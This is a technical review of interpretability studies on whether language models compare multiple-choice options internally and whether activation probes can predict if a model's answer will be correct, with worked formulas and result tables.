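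Training for isolation may also transfer less well to new tasks. On JevBench, Prism-1 scored 3.6 and 4.1 points below the letter format, although the difference was significant in only one of six runs. Many of the other questions ask for the topic of a post or the purpose of a customer's message, and a model can judge the options for these one at a time.

One task in the collection, deciding which of two headlines drew more clicks, does seem to call for comparison. There the letter format led by 11 points in Gemma and 6 in Qwen. But swapping the headlines changed 22% of the letter-format answers in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, and the lead disappeared when Teng and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right in both orders.

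Comparing options therefore seems to improve accuracy little once a model has learned to answer without doing so, except when the options refer to each other. This does not show whether an ordinary model compares its options, since training can teach a model to reach the same accuracy in a different way.

### When a wrong answer leads at first

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for competition between answers inside 18 unmodified language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some of their questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known, and a whale is a mammal but looks like a fish. They used the logit lens at each layer to calculate the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one.

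In OLMo-2 13B, the log-odds on such capital questions were negative in the middle layers, favoring the tempting wrong city, and became positive later, favoring the right one. They favored the tempting city at every layer of GPT-2 and the right city at every layer of Llama 3.1 405B. When the wrong city was not especially tempting, the log-odds favored the right one at every layer of all three models.

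To measure the size of the reversal, Hu and colleagues let m be the lowest log-odds at any layer. If m is negative, their measure is

change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − m

If the log-odds fall to −2 and end at 3, the change of mind is 2. If they never fall below zero, it is zero. The change of mind was higher for tempting wrong answers in the questions about capitals and animal categories, but not in the tests of gender bias or logical arguments. Medium-sized models had the largest values.

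This shows that two candidates can swap places between layers, but not that either affects the other. If Chicago's score rises early and Springfield's rises later and further, the lead will change even if the model computes each score separately. Some of the capital questions, including those behind the OLMo example, listed no options in the prompt, so the competing answers came from the model's memory.

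A more direct sign of interaction would be a combined effect that differs from the sum of its parts. Let m be the logit of the dolphin minus the logit of the shark. If the model scores them separately, editing the shark changes one term and editing the dolphin changes the other, so the effect of both edits on m is the sum of their separate effects. With + and − for the two versions of each edit, the departure from this is

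I = ¼ · [m(+,+) − m(+,−) − m(−,+) + m(−,−)]

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, measured this quantity in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. One task gave facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and then asked about one of the two people. The other was about grammatical number. Neither task used multiple-choice questions. Shu edited the activations for two facts at once, either at the same token position or at separate ones. The interaction was larger when the edits shared a position in all 18 combinations of model, task and depth.

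If multiple-choice questions behave in the same way, the options should interact most strongly at the final position, where attention heads bring in information about all of them. The added-option results also suggest this. But some non-additivity is normal in a network with non-linear parts, and Shu did not test whether it improves the answers. Repeating the measurement with edits to two answer options would be easy and would give direct evidence about whether the model processes the options jointly.

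### Supporting an option or eliminating the others

People often answer multiple-choice questions by crossing out the wrong options. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructing a model to do this changes what happens inside it. They gave each question a support prompt asking for the correct option and an elimination prompt asking for the incorrect ones. Both prompts ended with the same new token, which had no learned meaning, so its activation could only reflect the text before it.

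In Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations from the two prompts were mixed at layer 1, clearly separate at layer 11 and less separate at layer 27. The researchers then ran one prompt but replaced the final token's activations with those from the other prompt, at layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. The table gives the results before and after the exchange on 17 MMLU subjects and on MedQA-CH, a set of Chinese medical questions. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right with both prompts, divided by the number it got right with at least one.

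| Model and questions | Support prompt | Elimination prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points and overlap by 1.2 to 5.3. It is surprising that both directions helped, because if the exchange simply carried over the other prompt's answer, the two accuracies should swap. In GLM on MMLU, the support prompt's accuracy did end up close to the elimination prompt's original accuracy. But the elimination prompt's accuracy reached 72.4%, higher than either prompt's original accuracy.

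The scoring rule may explain part of the gain. Gao and colleagues ran two wordings of each prompt, took a strict majority vote and counted ties as wrong, so both wordings had to give the right answer. An exchange that only made the two wordings agree more often could raise the reported accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that the activations at the final token affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the options interact. A model could eliminate the shark, the trout and the octopus one at a time without comparing them, and the two prompts would still produce different activations because their instructions differ.

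### Longer lists and near-duplicates

If comparing options helped more when there were more of them, scoring each option in isolation, as Prism-1 does, should fall behind as the list grows. Teng and colleagues tested this with 300 newsgroup posts and 5, 10 or 20 possible topics. When an answer counted only if it was right with the options in two different orders, Prism-1 beat the trained letter format at every list size, by 3.1 to 4.1 points in Gemma and 2.4 to 3.2 in Qwen. Even with a single order, the letter format led in only one of 18 comparisons, by 0.3 points.

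A longer list of options usually lowers accuracy even if they don't interact, because each wrong option is another chance for a mistake. Suppose every wrong option has a 2% chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the rest. Accuracy would be 0.98³ ≈ 94% with four options and 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 68% with twenty.

Ahmmed and Tuhin took questions with four options and added five paraphrases of one wrong option. The accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, which scores each option separately, fell from 96% to 57%. They attribute the drop to crowding in the softmax, but crowding lowers the right option's probability without changing which option has the highest score. For the answer to change from right to wrong, one of the paraphrases must have outscored the right option when the original wording had not.

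Their remedy is to reduce the scores of options that resemble others:

new score = s_m / T − log c_m

Here T is a constant that rescales the scores, and c_m is roughly the number of options similar to option m, including itself, as measured from their activations. An option with five exact copies has c = 6 and loses log 6 = 1.79. This correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 57% to 74% without any training. On Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers, it raised accuracy from 43% to 51% when the paraphrases were included, but lowered it from 75% to 72% when they were not.

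For Laya, which reads all the options together, the paraphrases cut accuracy from 88% to 56%, and the correction left it at 56%. In the questions where a paraphrase had overtaken the right option, the right option's activation was so similar to the others that the right option received an even larger reduction than the paraphrases. Blocking attention between the options and training the small additions raised accuracy to 74%. Part of this gain may come from the training, which included questions with paraphrased options.

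The correction for similar options is a simple form of joint processing, since an option's final score depends on which others are present. It improved accuracy in Qwen because when a list has six versions of one wrong answer, comparing the options shows that most of them are the same candidate, which can't be determined from any single option.

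## Does the way options are processed predict a right answer?

With enough training, models can answer without comparing the options and lose little average accuracy. But there is only indirect evidence on whether the way an unmodified model processes the options in a given question predicts whether it will answer that question correctly. Researchers have related accuracy to the similarity of activations, the disagreement between probes and the sharpness of attention, but none of these measures how much the options influenced one another. A direct approach would apply the log-odds test to every question and check whether the size of the shift predicts errors better than the model's confidence does.

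Many of the results also concern averages, which can mislead. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and some measure equals 1 for every question in the first model, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Across models, the measure correlates perfectly with accuracy. Within each model, it is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. If we pool all 300 answers, the AUROC rises to 0.61 because the better models have higher values and more right answers. To predict individual answers, a measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones within one model, on one set of questions in one format.

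### Answer tokens that lie close together

An early study, *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva, 2020), did look at individual answers. It used DistilBERT, a six-layer encoder in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides. The model had to mark the words in a passage that answer a question, with no options to choose from. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which uses Wikipedia articles, and SubjQA, which asks about opinions in customer reviews.

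For an answer of n tokens, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the activations of all pairs:

similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (over j < k) cos(h_j, h_k)

After PCA was used to remove directions with little variation, the average last-layer similarity on the test questions was higher when the model had answered correctly, by 0.095 on SQuAD and 0.129 on SubjQA. In the first three layers the differences were much smaller, and on SubjQA the similarity was lower for correct answers.

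They then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using the mean and standard deviation of the similarities at each layer. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Input to the predictor | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the more common outcome) | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| Similarities | 49.2% | 69.4% |
| Simple heuristics | 87.2% | 61.9% |
| Heuristics and similarities | 87.9% | 74.6% |

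The heuristics include the length of the answer and the number of words it shares with the question. On SQuAD, the heuristics accounted for almost all of the predictive performance, and the similarities alone were little better than no input. On SubjQA, adding the similarities to the heuristics raised the score by 12.7 points. A more elaborate version of the similarity features raised the best combined scores to 88.4% on SQuAD and 76.4% on SubjQA. Muttenthaler and colleagues also list a score of 90.5% for SubjQA, but that version used information about whether each test answer was right, so the score is only an upper bound.

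The 91.4% accuracy on SQuAD is less impressive than it looks. Always predicting the more common outcome gives a macro-F1 of 45.7%, which implies that this guess would be right about 84% of the time. It is also unclear whether the similarities were computed for the words the model marked or for the correct ones. One plot shows the correct answer's tokens, which nobody could identify without an answer key.

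### Covariance features add little to confidence

The tokens of one answer can be similar to each other even if the model doesn't compare answers. Eliasof's token covariance maps are more relevant to the question because they also include blocks for pairs of different options. The paper tests what can be predicted from four features of the maps: the lowest effective rank, the depth at which it occurs, how much the rank rises from there to the last layer, and the final cross/self ratio.

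The first tests concern whole models. Eliasof averaged the features over each benchmark and combined them with model size to predict the capability of a model left out of training. The predictions explained 68% of the variance between models. Features of the activations' spectrum alone explained 80% without using information about which tokens belong to which option, so the predictability of capability doesn't depend on the option blocks. The covariance features had a macro-F1 of only 0.245 at identifying a benchmark's family, again in a model left out of training. A version that rescales every activation to the same length reached 0.393.

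In a separate analysis with different features, predicting accuracy from covariance and model size, rather than size alone, improved the ranking of the 14 models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.94, and the model predicted to be most accurate was the most accurate. However, size alone fit the actual accuracy values better. The 14 models come from only four families, so the predictor had usually been trained on other models from the same family as the one left out.

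The results for individual questions are weaker. A model can answer a question directly or compare its options in pairs, which costs more computation, so it would help to know which questions need the second method. Eliasof tested several rules for making this choice:

| Rule for switching to pairwise comparison | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never switch | 43.3% |
| Low margin between the top two options | 44.3% |
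| Trained rule using confidence | 46.9% |
| Trained rule using confidence and covariance | 47.3% |

Adding covariance to confidence gave a gain of 0.4 points, but the confidence intervals for this gain include zero, and the advantage did not appear in most combinations of model and data set. Eliasof also tried to predict directly whether each answer was right. The features separated right from wrong answers in some settings, but not consistently in the larger models.

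Duplicating a wrong option causes errors but barely changes the geometry of the late blocks, so a predictor based on those blocks would miss these errors. But many of them may come from the scoring rule, because a model that reads "rainbow trout" twice can easily predict the second copy from the first. The second copy would then get a high score even if the model's assessment of that answer had not changed.

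### When a probe and the model disagree

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared two probes at the final position, one trained to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model chooses. Each probe has one output per option. They measure what they call the knowledge-prediction gap as the share of questions on which the first probe and the model pick different options.

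The next table shows accuracy and agreement for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes.

| Questions | Llama: model / probe | Llama: agreement | Qwen: model / probe | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% / 76.3% | 62.1% | 58.8% / 80.1% | 61.8% |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9% / 89.1% | 59.2% | 83.2% / 92.5% | 84.0% |
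| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% / 36.6% | 53.7% | 47.8% / 50.3% | 60.3% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 54.7% / 54.9% | 91.1% | 65.2% / 65.4% | 89.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% / 85.2% | 98.0% | 90.9% / 90.9% | 98.5% |

On TruthfulQA, disagreement between Llama and the probe was a useful warning that Llama's answer might be wrong. The two disagreed on 37.9% of the questions. If only Llama was right on b% of all questions, only the probe was right on (b + 19.6)%. These shares can add up to at most 37.9%, so b is at most about 9. Llama was therefore right on at most 24% of the questions where the two disagreed, and on at least 76% of those where they agreed.

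On the MMLU questions, the probe chose the same wrong option as Llama in at least 80% of Llama's errors, so comparing their answers would miss most of those errors. On GSM8K, Llama and the probe disagreed on 46% of the questions, but the probe was wrong in at least 45% of these cases. A large gap between the probe and the model therefore doesn't always mean that the model failed to use information it contained about the right answer.

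To compare the two probes geometrically, Park and colleagues treated the weight vectors of each one as spanning a subspace of the activation space. Let the columns of Q_K and Q_P be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the two subspaces. The principal angles between them satisfy

cos θ_i = the ith singular value of Q_Kᵀ Q_P

The subspaces coincide at an average angle of 0° and are perpendicular at 90°. On the three sets of questions with the largest gaps, the average was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and almost 90° in later ones. Random subspaces averaged 88.7°.

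Two signals can be related even when the angle between them is near 90°. For example, if the first two numbers in every activation are equal, a probe that reads the first and a probe that reads the second have perpendicular weights but always agree. The activations in the study behave somewhat like this. Their projections onto the two subspaces had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8, compared with less than about 0.2 for random subspaces. Weights trained in thousands of dimensions are also very noisy, so even two probes for the same target can have a large angle between them.

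Across eight benchmarks, those with larger angles tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama, so ranking the benchmarks by angle and by gap gives the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. For Qwen it was 0.619 and not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Because this relationship is between benchmarks, it can suggest that a model will use less of its decodable knowledge on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, but not which TruthfulQA questions the model will get wrong.

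Park and colleagues also changed the activations so that the model would follow the first probe. If z_K and z_P are the outputs of the probes for the right and the chosen option, and the columns of W_P are the weights of the latter, the new activation is

h_new = h + W_P (W_Pᵀ W_P)⁻¹ (α z_K − z_P)

The edit is the smallest change that makes the second probe's output equal to α times the first probe's. α is 30 when editing one layer and 10 when editing several. With six edited layers, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age, but by only four points on GSM8K.

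The edit is good evidence that the second probe's subspace affects the answer, but weaker evidence that Llama already encoded the right answers, because the first probe was trained on the answer key. On the BBQ questions, "undetermined" is right about half the time. Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases and the probe in 38% to 51%. Part of the probe's advantage may come from learning in training how often this option is right.

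### Right and wrong words supplied by the researcher

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gave seven models both the right and the wrong answer to 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport. One question asks whether a retired client of 68 should choose high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Each model processed the question alone, the question followed by a right word, and the question followed by a wrong one. If h_q, h_right and h_wrong are the three activations at one layer, the added words move the activation by

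d_right = h_right − h_q and d_wrong = h_wrong − h_q

In six models, the two movements had almost the same average length, with a difference of at most 5.5%, but they pointed in different directions. The cosine between them fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, which corresponds to an angle of 37° to 49°. With equal lengths r and an angle θ, the squared distance between the two activations is

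|h_right − h_wrong|² = 2r²(1 − cos θ)

so the separation comes from rotation. The seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, gave no usable result, probably because it split some answers into several tokens.

Marín describes this pattern as what rejection of a wrong answer looks like from outside, but leaves open whether the models reject the wrong word or adjust to it. Any two different words might move the activation equally far in different directions. Marín proposes adding an unrelated word of similar frequency as a control, which would show whether the pattern depends on correctness.

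The logit lens results fit adjustment better. The models favoured the right word after reading it, but after reading the wrong word they gave that word a higher probability than the right one, up to 11.5 times as high. In Gemma 2 2B, the right word's share of the two words' combined probability at the last layer was 93% after the right word and 8% after the wrong one. We would expect this near-symmetry from a model that simply favours the word it has just read.

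Marín also used activation patching, copying activations from the run with the right word into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect was near zero at all depths. In Mistral 7B, there was a small effect on one kind of question (0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.96), but no group of layers produced it consistently. Marín concludes that patching did not locate the distinction in any single layer, and that the distinction may build up over many layers.

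The null result is difficult to interpret because the question is identical in both runs and the added word comes last. Replacing the whole activation at that word should make the rest of the run identical to the run with the right word, giving full recovery at every layer. Replacing an activation at an earlier position should change nothing. An effect near zero at every layer therefore suggests that the patch missed the added word. In a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was close to 1 at every layer, and Marín excludes it as a software error. This design should produce values near 1, though not the 1.38 found on some questions.

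The geometric measurements raise a similar doubt. The cosine between the two movements is 1.00 before the first layer, although two different words should already have different vectors there. This would make sense if the measured position held the same token in both runs. Whatever the cause, we can't use the experiment to predict whether a model's own answer will be right, because Marín chose the answers.

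### How sharply the heads attend to one label

Attention is closer to the decision, since certain heads retrieve the chosen option or its letter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measured how decisively such heads in Qwen2.5-VL attend to one label, using the margin between the highest and second-highest attention weights on the option labels. A head that gives the labels A to D weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05 has a margin of 0.6.

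The researchers ranked all heads by their average margin and kept the four that were among the top ten for every set of labels. On V*Bench, a test of visual detail, they compared the margins of these heads with the model's accuracy:

| Labels | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| Names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
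| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation was 0.934. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, it was 0.930 across four sets of labels. With only four data points, a correlation of 0.93 has a p-value of 0.07. Most of the relationship on A-OKVQA comes from the difference between letters and numerals. The two sets of letters had margins of about 0.6 and the two sets of numerals about 0.5, but the accuracies of the two groups differed by only one or two percentage points.

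The result supports the idea that some labels make it easier for a model to retrieve its choice. But it concerns average accuracy across label sets, and a head can attend to the wrong label by a wide margin. Each question has its own margin, so it would be easy to check whether margins are larger for right answers than for wrong ones under the same labels.

### Knowledge and reasoning questions

The type of question can also create a link between internal measures and accuracy. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the right option from the final position, before the model began to answer. They compared two question sets that mainly require knowledge (BioMixQA and SciQ) with two that mainly require reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA).

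On the knowledge questions, the right option became easier to decode through the middle and late layers in all three models. On the reasoning questions, peak accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B was 29% to 34%, close to the baselines of 24% and 28% from always choosing the most common letter. Qwen2.5 7B did better, with 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA. These were 18 and 11 points above the baseline, compared with gains of 22 points on BioMixQA and 69 on SciQ.

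The two groups had different prompt templates, which could have caused the contrast, so Wang and colleagues ran all four benchmarks with both templates. The extra instructions in the reasoning template received attention, but attention to the question and options hardly changed, and the knowledge questions were easier to decode with either template. The template therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Other differences between the groups, including difficulty, could also contribute, since each group has only two benchmarks. If a model needs to write several steps to solve a problem, it can't have the answer before it writes any of them.

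The wrong options also differ between the groups. Wang and colleagues added either the right answer or a wrong one to each question and compared the final activations. After they subtracted the average similarity of random pairs, the activations for right and wrong answers were more alike on the reasoning questions. They suggest this may reflect how people write the options, since wrong answers to a reasoning problem often resemble the right one in wording and structure. Each prompt contained only one answer, so the differences can't come from comparing options within it.

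Another of their measures does separate right from wrong answers on the same benchmark. They asked Qwen2.5 7B to recall relevant knowledge and then answer, and measured the entropy of its attention as it wrote. This entropy is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. It has the same formula as the exponent in effective rank. Average entropy often did not distinguish right from wrong answers, but entropy fluctuated more while the model was writing a wrong one. This held on MathQA and LogiQA in a lower, a middle and an upper layer, and on SciQ in the lower and upper layers.

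This signal applies to individual answers, but it becomes available only as the model writes, and it doesn't isolate how the model processes the options. Response length may also contribute to the signal. Entropy over n tokens is at most log n, so its maximum rises as the text gets longer. Wang and colleagues sampled every response at 101 evenly spaced positions, which aligns long and short responses but doesn't remove this effect. Comparing right and wrong responses of equal length would remove it.

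Replacing the right option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on SciQ in all six models tested, and on MathQA in most of them. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect on SciQ accuracy. The models seem to depend heavily on the right answer being in the list, and often choose one of the wrong options when it is missing.

The fall in accuracy is compatible with both joint and separate processing of the options. "None of the above" is right only if all the other options are wrong, which a model could judge by processing them jointly. But a model that scores each option separately could also choose it, if the phrase usually scored lower than a right option and higher than a wrong one. For example, if "great white shark" scores 1, "rainbow trout" 0 and "none of the above" 1.5, the model picks "none of the above" whenever the dolphin is missing. If the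 shark scores 2, the model wrongly picks the shark.

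## Can activations predict a right answer before it is given?

Attention margins and covariance features have so far been of little help in predicting which individual answers will be wrong. A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict whether an answer will be correct, using questions the model has already answered. This also works for open-ended questions, where the model has no options to compare.

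### How to train such a probe

Researchers first give the model a large set of questions and store its answers with the activations. They then label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Labeling is simple when the answer is a letter. An open answer can be right in several wordings ("UK" or "United Kingdom"), so researchers often use another language model as a judge. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model may get different questions right.

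The researcher then chooses which token and layer to probe. The activation at the last prompt token can't depend on the answer, because the model hasn't written any of it. Later tokens may carry more information, but a probe that uses them is evaluating an answer the model has at least started. To choose the layer, the researcher tests several on a separate set of questions. The final test needs questions not used to fit the probe or choose the layer, since the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck.

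The simplest probe is the difference-of-means direction:

w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Before two right answers they were (3, 3) and (5, 3), and before two wrong answers they were (0, −1) and (2, −1). The means are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so w = (3, 4), which has length 5. The midpoint m between the means is (2.5, 1). The score of a new activation h is its distance from the midpoint along w:

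score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

A new question with activation (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3, so the probe predicts a right answer. A question with activation (3, −1) scores (0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −1.3, so the probe predicts a wrong answer.

This rule amounts to asking which mean is closer. Multiplying out the squared distances gives

|h − mean(incorrect)|² − |h − mean(correct)|² = 2 (h − m) · w

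so the score is positive exactly when the activation is nearer to the mean for right answers. For (5, 2), the squared distances are 25 and 2, and their difference of 23 is twice 11.5, as it should be.

Logistic regression can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot within both the right and the wrong answers. The difference of means ignores this variation, but it has less freedom to fit chance patterns. The midpoint doesn't affect AUROC, because subtracting it changes every score by the same amount. It is needed only to set a cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong".

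### Before the first word of the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used only open-ended questions, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. The probe read the activation at the last token of the question. The models then answered by always picking the most probable token, so each question had one fixed answer to label.

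The researchers compared layers using 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. Counting from zero, the best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the direction on other TriviaQA questions and tested it, without retraining, on unseen trivia and five other question sets. The table gives the AUROC.

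| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Countries of cities | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
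| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The probe needed little data. It already worked well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from more than 48,000.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the activation-based predictor with two alternatives. The first was to ask the model how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, to answer correctly. On trivia, this stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B it was almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six sets, as would happen if the model gave nearly the same number every time. The second was a classifier trained on the same labels, which used a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model instead of the original model's activations.

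On birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals, the activation probe beat both the text classifier and stated confidence in 22 of 24 cases. The text classifier was better for Qwen on medals (0.622), and stated confidence was better for Llama 70B on arithmetic (0.913). The second exception depends on the layer, since the trivia direction reached 0.979 on arithmetic at layer 32 instead of 76, but identifying that layer required testing on arithmetic questions.

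On trivia, however, a text classifier built from decision trees scored 0.83 to 0.90, higher than the activation probe for every model. So when new questions resemble the training questions, their wording alone can predict correctness better than the model's activations. The researchers believe the text classifiers learned patterns specific to trivia, which would explain why they did so much worse elsewhere. If so, the activations must hold something more general, but that could still be how difficult or obscure a question is.

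Some results suggest that the scores reflect a general sense of how familiar the subject is. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Some models also answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored even lower than the ones the models tried to answer and got wrong. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer in training, which explains the low scores, but not necessarily why they were lower than those for other wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction can also be read as confidence.

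Prediction failed most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. No method did well, and the activation probe was close to chance for most models. The same direction did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself isn't the obstacle. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out the steps. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for those trained on trivia, so the signal for word problems seems to lie along a different direction.

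A good AUROC on new questions also doesn't guarantee a usable warning. For Ministral 8B on city questions, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with the trivia cut-off was exactly 50%. With a direction and cut-off from the city questions, accuracy was 77%. The trivia direction ranked the city questions well, but the scores had shifted so far that nearly all of them must have fallen on one side of the old cut-off. Using such a probe on a new kind of question therefore requires at least some labelled answers to reset the cut-off.

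### Will the code work?

The prompt alone also allows a good prediction of whether a model will write a correct program, even though a program is much longer than the answer to a trivia question. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would be correct. On 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench collection, its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.881, and non-linear probes did no better. The standard deviation over 50 random splits was 0.008, but all the splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the uncertainty for new tasks is probably larger.

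Hard tasks often have long descriptions, and the length of the prompt by itself gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, we can fit a straight line for each number in the activation,

h_k = a_k + b_k · length + r_k

and train the probe on the remainders r_k only. The AUROC fell to 0.842, so most of the signal survived. The subtraction removes only the part of each number that rises or falls in a straight line with length, so a curved relationship could remain. Length is also just one sign of a hard task, and a short description can conceal a difficult algorithm.

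Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, controlled for difficulty in another way, by comparing activations for correct and incorrect programs written for the same task. Task and difficulty are the same within each pair, so they cancel when the activations are subtracted, and the remaining difference must come from the programs. The resulting direction is better evidence of a correctness signal, but it is available only after the code has been written.

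### Which signals carry the information?

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared activations with other internal signals in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using open trivia questions and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They took the activation at the first output token. They also applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how uncertain the resulting prediction was and how highly it ranked the token that the model wrote. Another signal, the parametric knowledge score, measures how much each feed-forward part changes the logit lens prediction. It is based on the idea that feed-forward parts supply facts learned in training, so a large change may mean that the model is drawing on those facts.

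The table gives the average AUROC over the models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Signal | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, all layers | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.80 (0.71–0.94) |
| Activation, best layer | 0.68 (0.62–0.77) | 0.70 (0.58–0.74) |
| Parametric knowledge score | 0.74 (0.72–0.77) | 0.54 (0.54–0.56) |
| Confidence stated after answering | 0.64 (0.51–0.78) | 0.57 (0.50–0.63) |
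| Confidence stated without answering | 0.62 (0.54–0.74) | 0.52 (0.49–0.54) |

Liu, Jain and colleagues summarise their results as about 75% accuracy from the first output token. For some models, this is hardly better than predicting without the activations. On TriviaQA, the activations of Gemma 2 9B gave 78.5% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.62, while always predicting a right answer would have given 73.5% accuracy. They also write that raw activations did nearly as well as the logit lens. This is roughly true for accuracy, but the logit lens had a higher AUROC for every model on TriviaQA, by 0.05 to 0.22.

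The classifier probably put the raw activations at a disadvantage. A random forest combines many decision trees, each splitting the data on one number at a time. A direction like w is spread over thousands of numbers, none very informative alone, so a forest will have trouble finding it. The much simpler difference of means reached 0.73 to 0.83 on the same kind of trivia, one token earlier. Logit lens measures suit a forest better because each condenses a whole activation into one meaningful number.

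The parametric knowledge score predicted correct answers on trivia questions but was close to chance on MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model answers with a letter, and how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction at that point may depend little on whether the model's weights store the fact.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, reached a different ranking. They used Qwen3.5-9B and four groups of signals: activations at layer 17, output probabilities, the size and effect of what each layer adds to the residual stream, and attention between parts of the prompt. They trained a small neural network for each of the 15 possible combinations of these groups, then searched for the best set of networks to combine. Each network took as input the signals from all the tokens of the question and the finished answer. The training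 data were 30,000 questions that require linking several facts. They ran everything twice, with the question alone and with a supporting passage in the prompt.

Activations were clearly the best single signal. The next table compares them with all the other signals together and with the selected combination. The training data did not include PopQA, Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Each cell gives the AUROC without a passage, then with one.

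| Questions | Activations only | Everything except activations | Selected combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts | 0.834 / 0.929 | 0.832 / 0.910 | 0.839 / 0.932 |
| PopQA | 0.917 / 0.941 | 0.900 / 0.937 | 0.924 / 0.948 |
| Natural Questions | 0.795 / 0.880 | 0.754 / 0.854 | 0.814 / 0.896 |
| TriviaQA | 0.859 / 0.910 | 0.825 / 0.891 | 0.874 / 0.930 |

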